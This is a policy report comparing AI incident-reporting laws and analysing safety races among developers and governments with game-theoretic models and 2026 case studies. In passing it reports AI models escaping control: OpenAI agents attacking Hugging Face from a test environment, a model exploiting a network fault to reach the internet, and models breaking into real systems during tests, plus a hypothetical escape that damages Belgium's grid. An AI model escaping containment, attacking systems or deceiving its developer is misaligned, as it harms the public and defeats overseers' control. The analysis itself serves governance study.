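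The common model is the better description so far. Without any central authority, the three states have come to define a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in almost the same words. California's governor presented his state's law as a blueprint for others, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then amended its law to define large developers by revenue instead of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Cihon and colleagues recommend watching whether fragmented institutions organise themselves this way or remain inadequate.

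Most of the remaining differences are also easy to manage, because one rule is stricter than the others and meeting it satisfies them all. New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles catastrophic risks, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. A developer can write one document that satisfies New York and publish it everywhere. Illinois wants summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format, and the other states should have no reason to refuse that format.

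The gap between the American states and the EU is wider. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would normally come under the EU's rules but none of the three state laws. The EU also wants reports on more kinds of harm, including violations of fundamental rights and serious environmental damage, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

If an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, the states would require a report only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. In the EU, the attack might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which developers must report within five days. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* points out that the Code does not settle the criteria for reporting, so developers may still be unsure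 whether they have to report it.

Even specialists can lose track of the details. The law firm Cooley says the Illinois law takes effect in January 2028, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives January 2027. The text requires disclosure statements from January 2027 and sets no later date for incident reports. A developer that relied on the 2028 date could miss a year of duties.

### One incident under all four laws

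Suppose a large developer in San Francisco sells a frontier model in all three states and the EU. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 it learns that the model has escaped its control, shut down part of Belgium's electricity grid and damaged a power station beyond repair. Three hospital patients were injured, but other power stations have restored the supply and the danger has passed.

Belgium is far from Illinois, but none of the three state laws limits a critical safety incident to harm inside the state. A loss of control that causes bodily injury qualifies in each of them. In the EU, the permanent loss of the power station should count as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which has the shortest deadline, two days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The developer would owe five reports:

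| Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office | Wednesday 3 March |
| New York's AI office, in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March |
| Illinois Attorney General | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 16 March |

If the power were still off and more patients were in danger, the developer would also have to alert a suitable police or safety authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The three states word this duty almost identically, so one call might satisfy all three, which would bring the total to six reports.

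Writing the reports should not be very expensive. The states all require the date, a short plain description and the reasons the incident qualifies, so the developer could send almost the same document to each of them by Wednesday. Even if every report after the first cost $20,000 in lawyers' time, the extra $80,000 would be less than 0.02% of the revenue of the smallest developer that counts as large. Mistakes could cost much more, because New York and Illinois can each fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report, and one oversight could lead to both fines.

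The greater burden is probably on engineers' attention. In the first three days, the engineers who understand the failure also need to contain it, and they would have to explain it to several offices at once. They would also have to send any later correction to every office. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that the EU expects regular updates as well.

Who receives an incident report also affects what a developer is willing to write in it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But in Illinois, one copy goes straight to the attorney general, who is responsible for suing developers under the law, so a cautious lawyer might remove useful guesses about the incident's cause from every version.

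Officials may also lack a full account of the incident even after five reports. California and Illinois allow their officials to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but neither law mentions regulators in other states. New York's office may share reports with any government body. If it didn't share them, and the developer waited until each deadline, California could learn of the incident 12 days after New York and Illinois.

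All three states allow for a federal reporting law that could replace some of this paperwork. Under California's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the state can accept a federal report if the federal requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. New York can do the same but requires a copy. Illinois would also require the federal law to include comparable independent audits. If a federal law met all these conditions, the developer would have to file three reports instead of five: one to the federal authorities, a copy to New York and one to the EU.

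Recognition could also extend across the Atlantic. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would let some developers satisfy one of its duties by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) aims to align incident monitoring under the AI Act with a common reporting framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both measures would make it easier for one piece of work to satisfy several regulators, though neither would reduce the number of regulators.

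### Why technical standards diverge

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products work together or lets people measure them in the same way. Everyone may want a common standard and still fail to get one because they disagree about which to adopt.

Suppose two developers have each designed a way for AI agents to identify themselves to banks. Each would rather that both used its own design, since its engineers already know it. These are their profits, in millions of dollars:

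| | B uses A's design | B uses its own design |
|---|---|---|
| A uses its own design | A gets 10, B gets 6 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |
| A uses B's design | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 6, B gets 10 |

Both developers do better under either agreement than under a mismatch, but each has a reason to hold out for its own design. If they choose separately and neither can predict the other, there is an equilibrium in which each picks its own design 70% of the time and neither can do better by changing its own odds. They both use A's design 21% of the time, both use B's 21% of the time, and fail to match the other 58%. Each earns $5.1 million on average, less than the $6 million it would have earned by accepting the other's design at the start.

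Talks between developers about a common standard help only if one side concedes. A government could choose the standard for them, or a large customer could refuse to buy products that don't use the one it prefers. Developers could also hand the winning design to a neutral body, so that the losing side need not fear depending on a rival.

Early choices are also hard to reverse. Suppose ten companies use the same old standard, and each gains $1 million a year from every other company it can connect to. A new standard would be worth an extra $3 million a year to each user. If all ten switched, each would be better off. But a company that switched alone would gain $3 million and lose $9 million, so none would want to go first. Once four had switched, a fifth would get $7 million by switching ($4 million from connections and $3 million from the better standard) and $5 million by staying, so the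 rest would follow.

This example leaves out the cost of replacing equipment, and that cost is why the problem in Baltimore lasted so long. A city has to pay for new hydrants immediately but may wait decades for a fire in which they make a difference. American fire-protection experts adopted a national standard for hydrants and hoses soon after the fire, but a century later only 18 of the country's 48 most populous cities were reported to have hydrants that met it.

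AI rules could become hard to change in the same way. Agreeing on a format for incident reports is easier before thousands of companies have built software around different ones. However, if people agree too early, they may settle on a test before they know which tests predict real accidents. It is safer to standardise early how reports record the date, severity and description of an incident than to fix one measure of how dangerous a model is.

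### Europe's late standards

The AI Act gives 27 countries one law, but it describes many duties in general terms. For example, a company that sells AI for hiring decisions must make it appropriately accurate and allow people to oversee it. European standards bodies write harmonised standards, which turn these duties into requirements that a company can test. If a company follows a harmonised standard that the EU has officially published, authorities presume that it complies with the matching part of the law.

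In 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first draft reached public consultation only in October 2025. The main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

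Without the standards, companies would have had to guess what counted as accurate enough, and their assessors might have guessed differently. Even a single law can be applied inconsistently if nobody has agreed how to measure compliance. Illinois could have a similar problem in 2028. The state requires audits that follow generally accepted auditing standards, but Schruers argues that lawmakers first need to decide what an AI audit would measure.

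Europe's delay results mainly from centralisation. CEN and CENELEC bring together national bodies from more than 30 countries, and agreement among so many takes time. If each country had written its own standards, some would probably have finished earlier, but a company selling across Europe might have had to meet dozens of different ones. Waiting is reasonable if it produces one good standard, though job applicants have less protection in the meantime.

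### How AI agents came to share protocols

Incompatibility has been less of a problem for AI agents, which need to connect to databases, calendars and other software. If developers build a separate connector for every pair of model and tool, 10 models and 100 tools require 1,000 connectors. With a common protocol (a shared set of rules for exchanging messages), each model and each tool needs only one, for a total of 110.

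Anthropic published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024. Its competitor OpenAI adopted it the following March, and Google announced support soon afterwards. In April 2025 Google published a protocol for a different purpose, communication between agents. IBM had a similar one and merged it into Google's later that year. In December 2025 Anthropic gave its protocol to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

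No government imposed this agreement. The developers had advantages that cities with pipes already in the ground lacked. They were choosing early, when software took little work to change, and each gained immediately from tools that others had built. Anthropic had also published its protocol for anyone to use, so its rivals risked little by adopting it.

A protocol can connect agents well and still be unsafe. The first version of Anthropic's protocol had no standard way for a remote tool to check whether a user had authorised an agent's request, and its developers added one in March 2025. When everyone uses the same protocol, they all share its weaknesses until somebody fixes them. Companies also have less commercial reason to agree on features that mainly help outsiders, such as a record of who is responsible for an agent that causes damage.

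### What differing state laws cost

The CCIA's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 makes the burden look much larger than it is. Only 131 of them, or 12%, became law, which is fewer than three per state. Many AI laws, such as those on how a state's own agencies may use AI, do not apply to developers. Only two of that year's state laws, California's and New York's, regulate catastrophic risks from frontier models.

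Trevor Wagener, the same trade association's chief economist, estimated in November 2025 that the federal budget would gain about $600 billion by the end of 2035 if a national law displaced the states' AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster AI adoption. The figure therefore does not measure what companies spend to comply with different laws.

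Federal taxes take about 17% of national output, so an extra $561 billion would require about $3.3 trillion of extra output, or roughly 1% of everything the United States is likely to produce over the period. State AI laws might slow adoption enough to lose that much output if they became far stricter, but the assumed slowdown comes from the association, whose members want the laws overridden. If the laws slowed adoption only half as much, the saving would fall to about $320 billion. A full comparison would also count any harm the laws prevent.

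Small companies have a stronger complaint. Suppose it costs $20,000 to find out what each state requires of a chatbot, or $1 million for all fifty. A company with $2 million in revenue would spend half of it, while one with $10 billion would spend 0.01%. Schruers warns that some services may leave states where compliance is too difficult, and that states may define AI products differently. The frontier laws largely avoid this problem because they reserve their most expensive duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Laws on ordinary consumer products often have to cover small companies too, so common definitions would help most there.

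### States as laboratories

Doug Fiefia defends differing state rules by calling the states laboratories of democracy, which can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. Illinois is about to provide one such example with its audits. Other states can copy the audits if they find serious problems that developers had missed, and only one state will have made the mistake if they turn out to be expensive formalities.

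A good experiment also needs a comparison. If one state requires schools to disclose their use of AI and its neighbour doesn't, researchers can compare what happens to the pupils. Frontier models are harder to compare across states, because developers usually sell the same model everywhere. An audit required by Illinois could make the model safer in Ohio too, and comparing the two states would then show no difference even if the audit worked. States can still learn how much an audit costs, whether enough qualified auditors exist and whether developers give them proper access.

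They could also learn whether a 72-hour deadline produces better information than a 15-day one. California will publish yearly summaries of incidents from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. But the states will combine the reports and remove the names, so an outsider who saw one incident in each state's summary could not tell whether all three were the same incident. The states could easily solve this by giving each incident a shared reference number.

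## Competition that lowers safety among developers

In a race to the bottom, developers take less care than they would like because their rivals do or might. Developers can also take too little care for other reasons, such as underestimating a danger, running short of money or expecting other people to bear the harm. A critic who claims that developers are racing therefore has to show both that they take too little care and that they would take more if they had no rivals.

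Two news stories about OpenAI show why it is difficult to tell whether competition has lowered safety. In 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A company might shorten its reviews to release a model before a rival does, or because it has found faster ways to test. It might reorganise a team to save money. Neither story is evidence of a race unless somebody can connect the change to competitors.

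### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth $10 billion. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and expects $5 billion. If only one hurries, it has a 90% chance of winning, but there is a 20% risk that its model causes a disaster. If both hurry, each again has an even chance of winning, and the risk of a disaster is 36%, because the chance that both avoid one is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. A disaster voids the prize and costs each developer L.

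A developer that hurries alone expects 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2 from the prize, minus 0.2L from the risk of disaster. The other outcomes follow in the same way:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | Each gets 5 | A gets 0.8 − 0.2L, B gets 7.2 − 0.2L |
| A hurries | A gets 7.2 − 0.2L, B gets 0.8 − 0.2L | Each gets 3.2 − 0.36L |

If B is careful, A does better by hurrying as long as 7.2 − 0.2L is more than 5, which means L is below 11. If B hurries, A does better by hurrying as long as 3.2 − 0.36L is more than 0.8 − 0.2L, which means L is below 15. B faces the same choice. Three values of L show how much depends on it:

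| L | A's payoff if both are careful | If only A hurries | If only B hurries | If both hurry | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6.2 | −0.2 | 1.4 | Hurry, whatever B does |
| 13 | 5 | 4.6 | −1.8 | −1.5 | Do the same as B |
| 20 | 5 | 3.2 | −3.2 | −4 | Be careful, whatever B does |

When L is 5, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so both hurry and get 1.4 each, when they could have had 5 each if neither had hurried. They face the same dilemma at any value of L below 11.

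Between 11 and 15, neither developer gains by changing its choice alone, whether both are careful or both hurry, so either outcome is stable. Above 15, being careful is always the better choice, and there is no race.

A developer in a race can't necessarily escape by quitting. When L is 13 and B hurries, A loses 1.8 on average by being careful and 1.5 by hurrying. If A gave up AI altogether, it would lose 2.6, because it would still bear its share of B's 20% risk. So a company can fear AI, wish that nobody were building it, and still do best by building it quickly.

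L includes only the developers' own losses from a disaster, such as lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps their own lives. If the public also lost 200 in a disaster, a developer that hurried alone would impose an expected loss of 40 on other people for a gain of at most 2.2. The limits of 11 and 15 rise in proportion to the prize. If the prize doubled to 20, hurrying would always be in a developer's interest when L was below 22, so a developer that used to be careful might start to hurry just because the market had grown.

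Developers may also disagree about the risk. If one thinks hurrying carries a 5% risk of disaster when the true risk is 20%, it will hurry whatever its rival does, unless it would lose at least 71 in a disaster. Convincing that developer of the true risk could improve safety more than a large fine would.

### Assurance and enforcement

When L is 13, each developer only needs assurance that the other will be careful. Each wants to be careful if the other is, so neither would break an agreement that it expected the other to keep. Being careful is the better choice for A if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that B will be careful too. The threshold is 71% when L is 12 and 21% when L is 14. An outside evaluator who can tell each developer how the other tests its models might provide enough assurance.

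When L is 5, assurance doesn't help, because a developer that knows its rival will be careful still gains 1.2 by hurrying, so somebody has to enforce the agreement. A fine of more than 1.6 would make care the better choice whatever the rival did. If inspectors caught only half of the developers that hurried, the fine would have to exceed 3.2.

Laws can also turn one case into the other. Suppose a new liability law makes a developer pay for more of the harm it causes, which raises L from 5 to 13. The developers then need only enough trust in each other, although courts have to enforce the law. However, a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability works poorly for the largest disasters.

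Few people know what L is for a real developer, and executives have reasons to misstate it. A company that wants to avoid fines will say assurance is enough, while one that wants the government to restrain its competitors will say only enforcement works.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. The chance that this AI causes a disaster is 1 − s.

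A strong team can therefore lose to a reckless one. If a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses safety of 0.9, it scores 0.6. A weaker team with a capability of 1.2 can choose safety of 0.4, score 0.8 and win, with a 60% chance of disaster.

In the model, a team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the team's enmity towards the others. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins safely, while a team with an e of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model gives every team the same zero payoff after a disaster, so no team can suffer less from it than the others.

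Armstrong and his colleagues found the equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its own safety level, under three assumptions about what the teams know:

| What the teams know | Safety in equilibrium (1 if the formula gives more than 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | μ / (en) |
| Each team knows only its own capability, c | c / (en − e + 1) |
| Everybody knows every team's capability | Δ / e for the leading team, where Δ is its lead over the next team |

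The formula in the top row comes from weighing what a team gains and loses by cutting its safety slightly. The cut raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already wins one time in n, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ / (en).

The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

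| | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities raises the danger on average because it can reveal that a race is close, and close races are the most dangerous. Suppose two teams with complete enmity learn that their capabilities are 1.50 and 1.45. The leader can keep a safety level of only 0.05, because at any higher level its rival would gain by cutting safety to overtake it. Disaster is then 95% likely. If the capabilities were 1.9 and 0.5, the leader could maintain complete safety. Knowing the capabilities therefore makes the second pair safer and the first pair less safe, but on average two teams are safer when they know nothing about them.

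However, when enmity between teams is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own. It is still at least as safe for no team to know any team's capability, including its own.

Adding teams usually increases the danger, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. This is an argument for centralised development, but the model partly assumes its conclusion. The only drawback of precautions in the model is that they reduce a team's chance of winning the race, so a team with no rivals would always take complete precautions. A real monopolist might take fewer if most of the harm fell on outsiders. The model also omits what the winners might do with their power.

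It also has only one finish line. Real developers release model after model, and the lead has changed hands often, so a company that falls behind this year can catch up next year. They also see some of what their rivals do and can respond to it.

### Models of a continuing race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for such responses. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable of their AIs gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A pause doesn't remove this risk at once, because existing AI remains dangerous until safety research catches up.

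Their results resemble those of the two-developer game. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, both racing and pacing (keeping development in line with safety) are equilibria. When it is high, only pacing is. Suppose racing together would raise each firm's profits by 10% a year and pacing together would raise them by 5%. If the firms start level with each other and with safety research, both do better by pacing once racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than 5% a year.

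Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, since firms give up less by waiting for it. But even if safety research is almost as fast as development, each firm may still race because it expects the other to.

Fudenberg and Koh also nearly reverse the conclusion that Armstrong and his colleagues reached about secrecy. A firm that can hide its progress until release can build a large lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break an informal truce. Teams in Armstrong's model choose only once and can't respond to each other, so they have no truce to protect, and information about rivals only affects how much safety they give up to win. Frontier developers make many decisions over many years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better. Letting evaluators see unreleased AI models is therefore more likely to ease a race than to intensify it, though a very close race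 would still be dangerous.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. It argues that in a race to build AGI, the loss from a catastrophe that would hit everyone cancels out when each side decides whether to wait. In the two-developer game, this could happen if the risk is 20% whether one developer hurries or both do. If B is hurrying, A gets 4 − 0.2L by hurrying and 0.8 − 0.2L by being careful. A therefore gains 3.2 by hurrying, even if it would lose everything in a disaster.

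This argument depends on A's restraint doing nothing to reduce the risk. That may be nearly true if the danger comes from criminals who can use B's model instead, but it is false if A's model might escape from A's own computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's test environment, and more care at OpenAI could have prevented the attack whatever other companies were doing.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma model. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook how much racing encourages opponents to race. In the game, that would make the prize smaller than 10 or L larger than people think. Whether the argument is right depends on facts about AI risk that nobody can yet measure well.

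Several models suggest that developers who are behind are the most likely to rush. Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which the follower races while the leader eventually pauses. In the 2013 model, when teams know only their own capabilities, the weaker ones choose less safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar experimental result.

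*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with AI models in a related game, which shows why a player might behave this way. In each round, a company can develop safely, which costs money and moves it forward by 1, or unsafely, which moves it forward by 1.5 but adds to its risk of a setback. Only the winner bears that risk, so a company that is losing has little to fear from it. In reality, unsafe development can cause harm even if the company doesn't win, so the game is a poor guide to how often real companies would choose it.

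Companies would hurry to some extent even without rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into three parts: preferring profits now to profits later, ignoring harm to others, and competing for the prize. An agreement between developers would mostly affect the competition, so getting companies to account for public harm would also take a regulator or a liability law. The same paper summarises a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts those resources from safety towards speed.

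### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they promise to apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs strong safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

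OpenAI's executives enforce these promises on themselves. An internal advisory group reviews each model, but the executives appoint its members and can decide without it. The company's board can reverse the executives' decisions.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism. The full text sets several conditions. OpenAI must:

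- rigorously confirm that the rival has done this;
- judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announce the change publicly;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove it.

The framework says the last condition is there "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". That condition would prevent OpenAI from undercutting its least careful rival, but might not prevent a large fall in standards. Suppose three developers have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10, and a fourth releases a dangerous model with safeguards that rate 3. If all three had OpenAI's clause and met its other conditions, each could drop to 4. The least careful developer would then largely determine everyone's safeguards.

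The condition about overall risk is more important. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to design a weapon, OpenAI's safeguards against that use may achieve little. But three developers could each judge that they add only a little danger, even if the total they add is significant. The reasoning also applies poorly to a model that might escape, because a rival's weak containment doesn't make OpenAI's containment any less useful.

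The clause shows that OpenAI expected competitive pressure on its standards, but not that it gave in. If OpenAI used the clause to lower a safeguard, that would be good evidence of a race, and OpenAI has promised to announce any such change. The 2025 wording still seems to apply. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still referred readers to the April 2025 version.

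### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge in a new version on 24 February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

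This is stronger evidence of a race than OpenAI's clause, because Anthropic actually weakened a commitment and cited its competitors as the reason. The company also seems to think everyone would be better off if all developers were more careful, since Amodei proposed in September that they slow down together. The 2013 model predicts much the same behaviour. When everyone knows how capable each team is, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

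However, Anthropic weakened a promise about future behaviour, and nobody has shown that it tested its models less as a result. A company can also use competition as an excuse to drop a promise that has become inconvenient. An outsider could test whether competition was the real reason by watching whether Anthropic pauses when it has a significant lead.

The decision doesn't show whether Anthropic needs assurance or enforcement, because in the game a developer whose rivals are hurrying should hurry whether L is 5 or 13. The value of L would affect its choice only if it became confident that the others would be careful.

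### The pauses of 2026

Within six months, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work without waiting for an agreement.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI restricted how models in its research clusters could run code and use the internet. On 7 August it said that its next model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

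On 20 September, a model in training used a fault in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's new safety requirements are slowing releases.

OpenAI said these measures caused significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about half the average time between changes of lead at the frontier. The August pause covered only part of OpenAI's training, so the company probably lost less ground than this comparison suggests.

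After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic found that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests. It stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The pauses are evidence that developers can hold back despite competition. Leading developers had complained in July of pressure not to slow down alone, but OpenAI slowed down anyway a few weeks later. The accidents may have convinced both companies that either L or the risk of hurrying was larger than they had thought. They might then have wanted to be careful whatever their rivals did.

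But the pauses don't show a race to the top either. Each company was reacting to accidents involving its own models, and there is no sign that it paused to attract customers or to match the other. The pauses were also too brief to show much about how the companies would behave if safety required a much longer wait, since a developer might accept a delay of two weeks and refuse one of six months. Earlier competition might even have contributed to the accidents if it made the companies rush to set up their tests, but establishing this would require evidence about why the test environments were insecure.

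OpenAI says that it lost ground to competitors because of the September pause. It now wants developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each new level of capability, so that careful companies aren't at a commercial disadvantage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman had already called for common industry standards in August. A company that has just adopted stricter safeguards would want its rivals to adopt them too. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and a developer that fears being the only careful one would also be expected to make it.

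### Races to the top

In a race to the top, each developer gains by raising a standard. Suppose L is 5, so that hurrying would normally be the better choice whatever a rival does. Suppose also that customers and recruits prefer careful companies strongly enough to add 2 to a careful developer's payoff. If its rival is careful, a developer then gets 7 by being careful and 6.2 by hurrying. If its rival hurries, it gets 1.8 by being careful and 1.4 by hurrying. Being careful is now better in both cases, as it would be if a regulator fined developers 2 for hurrying.

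Altman's promise to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators is the clearest recent example of one developer imitating another's safety commitment. The pressure from recruits that Amodei has described could produce similar imitation. But Altman made his promise under intense public attention, and outsiders can't yet tell whether the two companies' evaluators will have equally good access.

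Developers are much less likely to copy a competitor's safety measures when outsiders can't see them. A hospital choosing between two models can check whether each developer has published a safety framework, but not whether it has isolated its test network properly. If only visible measures bring in customers, a developer may spend too much on documents and too little on containment. Disclosing accidents could help, because an accident often reveals which precautions were missing.

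Developers could also compete by publishing useful methods. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and offered guidelines. If rivals adopt and improve these because customers or employees ask for them, rather than because a law requires it, that will be a race to the top. Developers first published safety frameworks voluntarily, but California now requires them from large developers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit the new laws, and said that some of them went further than the laws required.

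### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure that they don't break into computer systems;
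- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess them;
- appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies will also meet to set standards and best practices. The accord says it may later make sense to turn these steps into law (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

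The accord could give developers some assurance about one another, but a signature alone provides very little. A company that intended to hurry would also sign, because signing takes almost no effort and refusing would look bad. Developers would learn much more from their rivals' audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single method of testing. One company could therefore pass an easy audit while another passed a hard one, and neither would know how careful the other was. If L is 13, raising a developer's confidence in its rival from 40% to 50% is enough to change the developer's best choice, but the same ten-point rise from 20% is not.

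The accord is even less effective if hurrying is always to a company's advantage, because it has no penalties. It also does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so a company could keep every promise in it and still race.

The agreement is also too recent to count as evidence of either kind of race. Fierce competitors agreed to the same measures on the same day, with the president beside them, so nobody can tell which companies were following the others and which were trying to please the government. Better evidence would be a company that published a critical audit and fixed the problem before release, even though it lost customers to a competitor in the meantime.

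## Competition that lowers standards among governments and auditors

Governments and auditors can also lower their standards to win over developers. A state might weaken a safety law to attract a data centre that would otherwise go to its neighbour. An auditor might accept a poor safeguard so that the developer hires it again next year.

As with developers, a critic who claims that governments are racing to lower standards has to rule out other causes. A government may have relaxed a rule because it decided the rule was useless, feared losing a lawsuit, or gave in to lobbying by companies that never planned to leave.

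### Four premises

The argument that competition drives governments to lower standards needs four premises:

1. Developers can move.
2. Moving frees them from the rule.
3. Governments want developers enough to weaken rules for them.
4. The rule costs developers enough to be worth moving for.

Suppose two states, A and B, each have a safety rule that saves their residents $60 million a year in harm. A developer brings $150 million a year in taxes and wages. It splits its work evenly between the states if their rules are the same, and otherwise puts all of it in the laxer one. These are the states' yearly gains, in millions of dollars:

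| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | Each gets 135 | A gets 60, B gets 150 |
| A drops the rule | A gets 150, B gets 60 | Each gets 75 |

Each state does better by dropping the rule whatever the other does, so both drop it and end up with 75 instead of 135.

The race disappears if any premise is false. If the developer can't move, would still have to obey the rule after moving, or finds that the rule costs too little to justify moving, a state that drops the rule loses $60 million and gains nothing. If the developer brings only $100 million, neither state would drop the rule. When its neighbour keeps the rule, a state gets $110 million by keeping it and $100 million by dropping it. When its neighbour drops the rule, the state gets $60 million by keeping it and $50 million by dropping it.

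### Do the premises hold for AI?

A developer can change its legal home with some paperwork and choose among many places for its next data centre. It would find it much harder to move a finished data centre or a few thousand researchers, and it can't move its customers at all. So whether moving helps depends on what the rule applies to:

| What the rule applies to | How a developer could escape it |
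|---|---|
| Companies registered in the state | Register in another state |
| Training and research done in the state | Do the work elsewhere |
| Models sold to customers in the state | Stop selling there |
| Use of AI by the state's employers and schools | It can't, unless its customers move too |

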